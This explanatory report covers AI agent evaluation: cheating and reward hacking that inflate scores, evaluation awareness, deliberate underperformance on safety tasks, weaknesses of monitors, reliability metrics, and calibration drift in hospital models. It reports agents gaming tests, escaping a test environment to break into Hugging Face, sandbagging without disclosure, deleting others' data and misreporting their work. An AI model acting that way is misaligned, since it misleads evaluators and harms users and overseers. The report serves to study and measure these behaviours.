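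Marking all 11 as wrong would have given about 85.9%, so the choice of remedy affected the score more than the correction itself. All these changes are small, but the counts cover only what the first program missed, and Anthropic didn't recheck the lower-scoring single-agent setups.

Cheating had a much larger effect when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because discarding those attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

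METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, but it didn't publish the percentage. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold, though the figures for single models are rough because each model made only 23 attempts under each set of instructions.

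| Evaluation | Cheating counts as a pass | Excluded | Cheating counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, single agent (Anthropic) | 83.97% | about 83.9% | 83.73% |
| 22 models on hacking tasks (Kouremetis) | 41.5% | about 31% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (METR) | over 270 hours | 71 hours | 11.3 hours |

The two percentages in the middle column are calculated from the published figures, leaving out only the illegitimate passes.

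All of these corrections depend on what the reviewers count as illegitimate, which can change with how the task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine (a program that plays far better than any person) in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In five more runs, Astra never used the engine, and it lost every game.

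Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That is plausible, although Astra never mentioned the engine in its final reports. In the 100-run example, if reviewers agree on 8 of the 12 illegitimate passes and disagree about the other 4, the strict score could be from 68% to 72%.

### The December 2026 comparison

In early December 2026, news sites reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents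 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Some of the results follow, including four reported in a Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
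| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to come from a few odd scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%. Small differences mean much less, since a single scenario could account for GPT-6.2 Astra's whole lead over the two Claude models. Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others.

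Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than undeserved passes. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That behavior matters to anyone who uses an agent, but because the definition includes it, nobody can use Gray Swan's cheating rates to correct a score on another benchmark. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so, as with FrontierCode, outsiders can't easily check the grading.

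### Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use

A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way outside it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its measured cheating rate mostly reflects how it behaves when it suspects one. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 95% of test runs and never cheats in those, but cheats in 20% of the rest. Its measured cheating rate will be 1%, but its rate in ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, could be close to 20%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

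An agent that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better, though. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation, but the model still cheated more than the other public models. An agent might cheat more in an obvious test because it has less reason to expect that anyone will be harmed. So when an agent recognizes a test, its behavior there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, and the results could make it look either better or worse than it is. METR warns that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to avoid detection.

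### Scores that are too low

An agent can also score below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Judging its coding ability by the safety tasks alone would have underestimated it by more than a third.

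The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the decline. OpenAI links it to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, but did not find the exact cause. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Reviewing only the passed runs can't reveal this problem, because it affects the failed ones. A reviewer who reads a failed run may still not be able to tell whether the agent couldn't do the task or wasn't trying. OpenAI could see the difference because it changed the stated purpose and kept the tasks comparable. A tester who suspects both problems therefore needs to review the passed runs and, separately, compare results on similar tasks under different stated purposes.

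### How well the remedies measure cheating

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find illegitimate passes, but it is slow, so testers increasingly use another language model to do it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming problems and checked them against human review. A model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

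AISI used a similar monitor on its hacking tasks, in which agents search a simulated environment for a hidden string of characters. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of attempted cheating ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. A tester can estimate how many by running the monitor on known examples of cheating, as AISI did. If a review finds 12 illegitimate passes but catches only three quarters of all such passes, the true number is about 16, and the strict score is about 64% instead of 68%.

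Asking the agent how it did the task is not a reliable check. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of documents and compared their final reports with the transcripts. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file. It didn't tell the user in about four fifths of those runs, or roughly half of all runs. In these undisclosed cases, the agent missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file.

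Hidden checks are tests that the agent never sees. They should catch an agent that has written code only to satisfy the visible tests, but Gabor and colleagues found that these checks added very little to the other methods. They also have to stay hidden, and in METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests.

Some researchers instead use tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, so they don't have to judge its intentions. NIST describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. But this rate is weak evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can pass honestly. AISI once set an impossible task by accident, and the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service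 to try to reach AISI's own systems.

Efroni (2026) avoids part of this problem in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting detectable loopholes in an existing set of command-line tasks. A program can count how often agents use these loopholes, but the count leaves out any others that agents find.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but review is still necessary. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still obtained illegitimate passes, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, which a reviewer watching only for searches would miss.

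Rejecting a cheat corrects the score for that run, but it may not prevent cheating in later runs if agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Runs like these are not independent, so the usual margin of error for 100 runs would be too small.

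Whatever method a tester uses, once the review is done it takes almost no extra work to publish two scores, one counting illegitimate passes as passes and the other counting them as failures. The gap between the scores shows how much the result depends on the tester's judgement. A gap of zero is informative only if someone looked for illegitimate passes, so the tester should also publish how many transcripts reviewers read and what they counted as cheating.

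### Narrower systems and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames cheating by AI agents on reinforcement learning that relentlessly optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. Companies retrain the whole model for each new kind of task, and Acemoglu suspects that each round can distort its behaviour on other tasks in ways nobody can foresee. He proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and judging them by simpler metrics that are harder to game.

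One of Acemoglu's examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. One agent's reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it". This reasoning fits both the incentive to cheat on impossible tasks and Vaid's finding that cheating spreads.

The main objection is that a simple metric is often easy to game. AISI's hacking tasks belong to a well-defined domain and are scored only on whether the agent finds a hidden string, yet every model in the study tried to cheat. A simple metric usually leaves out more of what people want, which gives an agent more ways to score well without doing the task.

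The case for narrower systems is stronger. An agent that only does legal research needs fewer tools, so it has fewer ways to cheat, and a lawyer can check its work. But a company could get both benefits by restricting a general model's tools and having experts review the results. Acemoglu accepts that applications using only some of a general model's abilities are more realistic than separate models. The claim that retraining distorts the whole model is harder to assess, and Acemoglu says nobody can know for sure. Researchers could test it by training a narrow model and a general one with the same grader, then comparing how often each cheats on new tasks.

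## AI agents whose accuracy rose faster than their reliability

Passing a sound test without cheating shows only that an agent can do the task once. People who deploy it also need to know whether it will succeed the next time, whether a differently worded request will make it fail, and how much damage it will do when it fails. In 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An average success rate gives that failure the same weight as a badly formatted answer.

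In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 24 months. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The later models were substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability score was only slightly higher. It rose moderately on a test of customer service and hardly at all on a test of general assistant work.

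### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both have an accuracy of 70%, and a tester who runs each task once can't tell them apart.

Repeated attempts separate them. Testers use two measures, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

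pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% |

Which agent is more useful depends on the job. If a program can check whether a result is correct, as a thorough set of software tests can, the erratic agent can make five attempts and keep one that works. It will then solve nearly every task, while the steady agent will still solve only 70. This doesn't work for a job like issuing refunds, where every attempt takes effect. The steady agent is better for that kind of work, as long as someone knows which 30 tasks it fails and gives them to a person.

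A second copy of the same model may be a poor substitute for such a program. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

High pass^k scores are also hard to reach. An agent with the same chance of success on every task needs about 98% accuracy to get a pass^5 of 90%.

### Four dimensions of reliability

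Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database, for example to cancel a booking. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the 26 that those researchers had verified.

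Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its own confidence when it finished. It also received five paraphrases of each task's instructions. In other runs, the researchers changed the format of the data and the names its tools used, or made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

From these runs they computed 12 metrics, which they grouped into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

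| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Whether success survives a change in conditions | Tool faults, changed formats, paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is informative | Calibration (1 − ECE), AUROC, 1 − Brier score |
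| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

The metric closest to the example of the two agents is outcome consistency:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent would score 0.16 with an unlimited number of runs, but with only five it would average about 0.33, because a short series of random results often looks more uniform than it is. The published scores therefore tend to overstate consistency.

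Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a cap of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when someone rephrases its instructions scores 0.9. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent would still score 1 if the rephrasing made it fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed.

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

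Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The overall score leaves safety out and averages the other three dimensions:

Overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Here predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, and consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

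Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that does serious harm on one task in 100 has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, despite the serious harm. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet.

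This solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation on four tasks in 100 also scores 0.99. The paper also counts violations by severity, and those counts are more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds.

### What improved and what did not

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They took similar types of action each time but in different orders, and how much computing they used was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

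Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, which is odd because a tool error seems a more serious obstacle than a reworded instruction. Models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost to paraphrasing, and the newest ones generally did somewhat better.

Among the measures of predictability, calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in the Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

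The difference matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which work to check. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 30 wrong, and its owner checks the 30 results with the lowest confidence. With perfect discrimination, the owner finds all 30 errors. With an AUROC of 0.5, the owner finds nine on average, the same as by checking 30 results at random, however good the calibration is.

Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained their models to be better calibrated, but they can't confirm it because the training is secret. Rising accuracy could also explain some of the improvement. If an agent reports 95% confidence on every task and its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.10. Its AUROC stays at 0.5 because its confidence still doesn't indicate which tasks it is likely to fail.

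Safety also improved. The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

Only some agents became less consistent as GAIA tasks got harder. Others became more consistent, which can happen when an agent fails more of the tasks on every attempt. Gemini and many Claude models also took many more actions on the hard tasks, so their costs became less predictable.

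### Faulty tasks and measured calibration

Rabanser and colleagues also scored the agents on all 50 τ-bench tasks to measure the effect of the faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raised accuracy significantly. It also improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, and calibration improved most clearly.

Errors in an answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. For instance, an agent might report 90% confidence and succeed 90% of the time. If the answer key marks correct work as wrong on a tenth of the tasks, the agent's measured success rate drops to 81%, and it appears overconfident by nine points. Training the agent to be less confident would then make its true calibration worse.

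Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean set. One would expect this if a faulty task rejects the same correct answer on every run, because five failures out of five count as perfectly consistent. A high consistency score is therefore not evidence that the tasks are sound.

### Problems with the index

The overall score excludes, by design, how much an agent can do. An agent would get a perfect 1 for overall reliability if it solved one task out of 100 under every condition, and failed the other 99 in exactly the same way each time while reporting zero confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits, and the score makes sense only next to accuracy.

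However, the metrics depend on accuracy more than they are meant to. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence has no discrimination, yet its predictability rises from 0.79 to 0.91 when its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. Outcome consistency can fall as accuracy rises. If an agent that always failed a task begins to solve it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the lack of progress in consistency could therefore come from agents starting to solve difficult tasks some of the time.

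The weights are also a choice, and they can decide which of two agents comes out ahead.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Overall, consistency counted twice | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Rabanser and colleagues encourage people to change the weights in the overall score to suit their purpose. Users of a brainstorming tool, for example, might leave out consistency because the tool should not produce the same ideas every time. But the finding that reliability has barely improved is based on equal weights. Resistance to tool faults and format changes makes up two ninths of the overall score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, so they had little room to improve. Outcome consistency, which most people would probably think of first, counts for only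 a ninth. The results for each dimension are better evidence than the trend in the overall score.

Differences in temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also make it harder to compare old and new models. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't allow this, so they ran at their default settings. That may have made them look less consistent than older models. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

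The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, the standard error on an accuracy of 70% can be as large as nine points, so small differences there could be due to chance.

The researchers corrected the index after four readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency. Anyone who quotes the results should use the corrected version from the 2026 conference. Its appendix describes outcome consistency as adjusted for an agent's accuracy, but the formula in the main text divides by the same constant for every agent.

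If developers began to compete on the index, they could also raise it without making agents more dependable. An agent that failed difficult tasks in the same way every time would score higher on consistency, and reporting zero confidence on those tasks would raise its predictability score. Rabanser and colleagues warn that gaming their metrics could give people a false sense of security.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

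Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability will remove the need to measure reliability separately only if models reach perfect accuracy. An agent that gets everything right is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence. But they note that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. In the meantime, two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents do.

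The objection is stronger than it seems from this reply, because accuracy guarantees some consistency well before it reaches 100%. If repeated attempts are independent, pass^k can't be lower than the average accuracy raised to the power k. An agent with 99% accuracy therefore has a pass^5 of at least 95%. Rabanser and colleagues' results also partly support the objection, since calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size.

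But that guarantee covers only repeated attempts under the same conditions, not paraphrased requests. Accuracy also places no limit on how bad the remaining failures are. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day with 99% accuracy fails about 100 times a day, and those failures could be misspelled names or deleted files.

Reliability engineers, who study how often machines fail, also ask for more than accuracy. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the conditions of use and comes with evidence gathered under those conditions. By their definition, a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning is a failure, while an agent that notices a gap in its knowledge and asks a human for help has behaved reliably. Scoring based on right and wrong outcomes usually counts the correct answer as a success and the request for help as a failure.

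### Newer models on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether capability is enough to make the newest models dependable on easy tasks. They gave 18 models a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Unlike the tasks in GAIA and τ-bench, each question needs only a single reply and no tools.

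*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with questions in families of four, each made up of an original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related variants, these models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The highest score went to GPT-6.2 Astra rather than a Google model, as Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

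The drop from about 97% to 86% does not require any special weakness. If its errors were independent, a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. The stricter score makes the remaining errors easier to notice and is more relevant to someone whose work depends on several correct answers.

These percentages are also lower than a random sample of easy questions would give, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Four of the five older models came from Google and Anthropic, so the selection may have favoured questions that are hard for those companies' models, which could have given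 OpenAI's models a small advantage.

The strongest models are much more consistent than the weakest, but none is fully consistent, even on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues measured the gap between solving a family at least once in four attempts and solving it every time. Across all 18 models, this gap ranged from 7.6 points, for GPT-6.2 Astra, to 80.1 points. The top five models solved every family at least once, so they were able to solve them all but did not do so every time.

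Better reasoning may not close the rest of the gap quickly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

### Grading models on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which has no simple answer key. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them.

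Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back for revision every one of the October results if a person had submitted them. One mistake shows why mostly correct work can still be unusable. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and Astra's report gave no warning of the error.

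The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 80% per requirement the chance is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real requirements are not independent and vary in difficulty, but the calculation helps explain how a model can improve a great deal on average before anyone can use its work without corrections. It also means that usefulness could rise quickly once the average gets close to 100%.

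Epoch AI's test grades the quality of the work, not how much that quality varies between attempts, so it doesn't measure consistency directly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, so the test also tends to keep the tasks that models still fail.

Epoch AI now partly automates those charts, even though the model gets them right only most of the time. That can work when a person checks each chart before using it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say in their recommendations that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is not fit to work unsupervised.

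## Four hospital models whose calibration decayed after deployment

Hospital models can drift as patients, routines and computer systems change. In a study published in July 2026, Kopanitsa followed four models in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. During that time, nobody retrained the models or changed their inputs, alert thresholds or purpose.

| System | What it predicts | Predictions | Patients | Wait for the outcome label |
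|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 105,000 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within 6 to 12 hours | 410,000 | 26,000 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | A diagnosis in a specialist clinic | 96,000 | 74,000 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 68,000 | 55,000 | 7 to 30 days |

Kopanitsa compared each model's scores in validation (testing before launch), in the first six months of use, and in the period after that. System A's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.81 to 0.78. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71, and its calibration intercept, which should be 0, fell from 0.02 to −0.18 to −0.36. System B declined similarly, with its AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.79 to 0.75, its slope falling from 0.99 to 0.86 to 0.69, and its intercept ending at −0.41.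 System C's AUROC changed least, from 0.84 to 0.83 to 0.82, but its slope still fell from 1.02 to 0.93 to 0.85.

System D was the exception, with the largest fall in AUROC (from 0.86 to 0.83 to 0.79) and the smallest fall in calibration slope (from 1.03 to 0.95 to 0.89).

After six months, System A's predicted risks were already too extreme, but its AUROC had dropped by only 0.01. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would probably have left the model alone.

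### What a slope of 0.71 does to a patient's risk

The calibration regression converts a predicted risk into the risk that patients with that prediction actually have. With System A's later figures, it is

log-odds of the event = −0.36 + 0.71 × log(p / (1 − p))

A predicted risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.71 gives 0.984, and subtracting 0.36 leaves 0.624. That corresponds to odds of about 1.87 to 1, or a risk of 65%. The same calculation for other predictions gives:

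| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 65% |

The high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, an error the AUROC doesn't measure. The effect on alerts depends on where the hospital sets its threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients have predicted log-odds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2.9 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Their average predicted risk is about 9%, close to the rate of intensive care transfers in System A's data. If staff want to review everyone with a risk of at least 10%, the model flags about 294 patients, but about 405 have an actual risk that high. If they want to review only patients with a risk of at least 50%, the model flags 13, but only about 4 of those have an actual risk that high.

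Kopanitsa doesn't state which of two common methods produced the intercepts. The calculation above assumes that the slope and intercept came from the same regression. Many researchers instead fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept. In that case, −0.36 means that the predictions were too high on average. With that shift alone, a predicted 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 7%, so a 10% threshold would produce too many alerts instead of too few. A slope of 0.71 means that the predictions were too extreme under either method.

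### Which part of the data changed

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example because patients get older. In prior probability shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. In concept shift, the same inputs now correspond to a different risk, for example because a treatment has improved.

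These types affect the scores differently. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without it, every patient's log-odds should rise by

log(0.2 / 0.8) − log(0.1 / 0.9) = 0.81

A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of 69%. Only the intercept is wrong, since the slope is still 1 and the AUROC is unchanged.

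This kind of prior probability shift therefore can't explain the fall in System A's slope, and the share of patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% anyway. Covariate shift could explain it only if the model was already wrong about some kinds of patients who then became more common. Otherwise, the relationship between the inputs and risk must have changed.

Kopanitsa instead sorts drift by its source, which can be the passage of time, the patient population, or the workflow (how staff record data and how computer systems deliver it). A change in workflow can cause several statistical types of drift at once. If a laboratory starts returning results later, more results will be missing when the model runs, and a missing result will be a weaker sign of how ill the patient is.

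### Missing inputs and late data

To compare these sources, Kopanitsa tested which other changes were associated with a lower calibration slope. The candidates included telemetry, such as the share of inputs missing when the model ran and the delay before data reached it. The coefficients below are in standard deviations. In System A, a one-standard-deviation rise in missing inputs was associated with a slope 0.42 standard deviations lower.

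| Change | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data delay | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| How common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |

An asterisk marks a coefficient whose 95% interval includes zero. Missing inputs were clearly associated with slope in all four systems, and demographics in none. When Kopanitsa pooled the data and left out one system at a time, telemetry accounted for an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the population measures.

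The inputs missing in Systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed, which also suggests that working practices played a part. If nurses begin entering vital signs at the end of a shift, the model will run without them even though the patients are no different. The effect on its predictions depends on how it fills the gaps. A model that treats a missing value as normal, for example, can make a very sick patient look well.

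Other research supports the idea that data handling can matter more than changes in patients. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used live data from 26,864 hospital stays to test a model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection. The model's AUROC was 0.767, down from 0.778 on stored records from the year before, which is well within the margin of error. Its Brier score worsened clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the live and stored data, and less to changes in patients or care. For instance, staff sometimes backdate vital signs, so a stored record can contain readings that a live model would not have had in time.

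Fernández-Narro and colleagues found a different kind of likely cause in intensive care records from 2008 to 2019. The largest shift in the data came when the hospital adopted a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, and models that predicted deaths performed worse across that change. With only 12 yearly batches, though, anything else that changed around the same time could explain the results equally well.

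Kopanitsa presents these results as associations, and they don't establish that missing or late data caused the decay in the four models. Two things that both get steadily worse will be correlated even if they are unrelated. The pooled analysis includes a term for time, which removes a steady trend but not the effect of a shared cause, such as a new records system that changes both the inputs and the way staff record outcomes. Each system also contributed only 18 to 24 monthly readings.

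Kopanitsa reports that telemetry changed before calibration or along with it. When the two change together, telemetry is an early warning only because hospitals can see it immediately, whereas System C's outcome labels take up to eight weeks. A change in telemetry can also be a false alarm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that changes in a model's inputs did not always worsen its performance.

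Demographics describe patients only roughly, so the weak coefficients don't rule out a change in who was ill and with what. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied an Australian emergency department where patients' average age rose by only 1.7 years over six years. Their complaints on arrival changed much more, and so did the time since their last visit. Even there, changes in patients are hard to separate from changes in working practices, because a triage nurse chooses which complaint to record.

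### Whether calibration fails first

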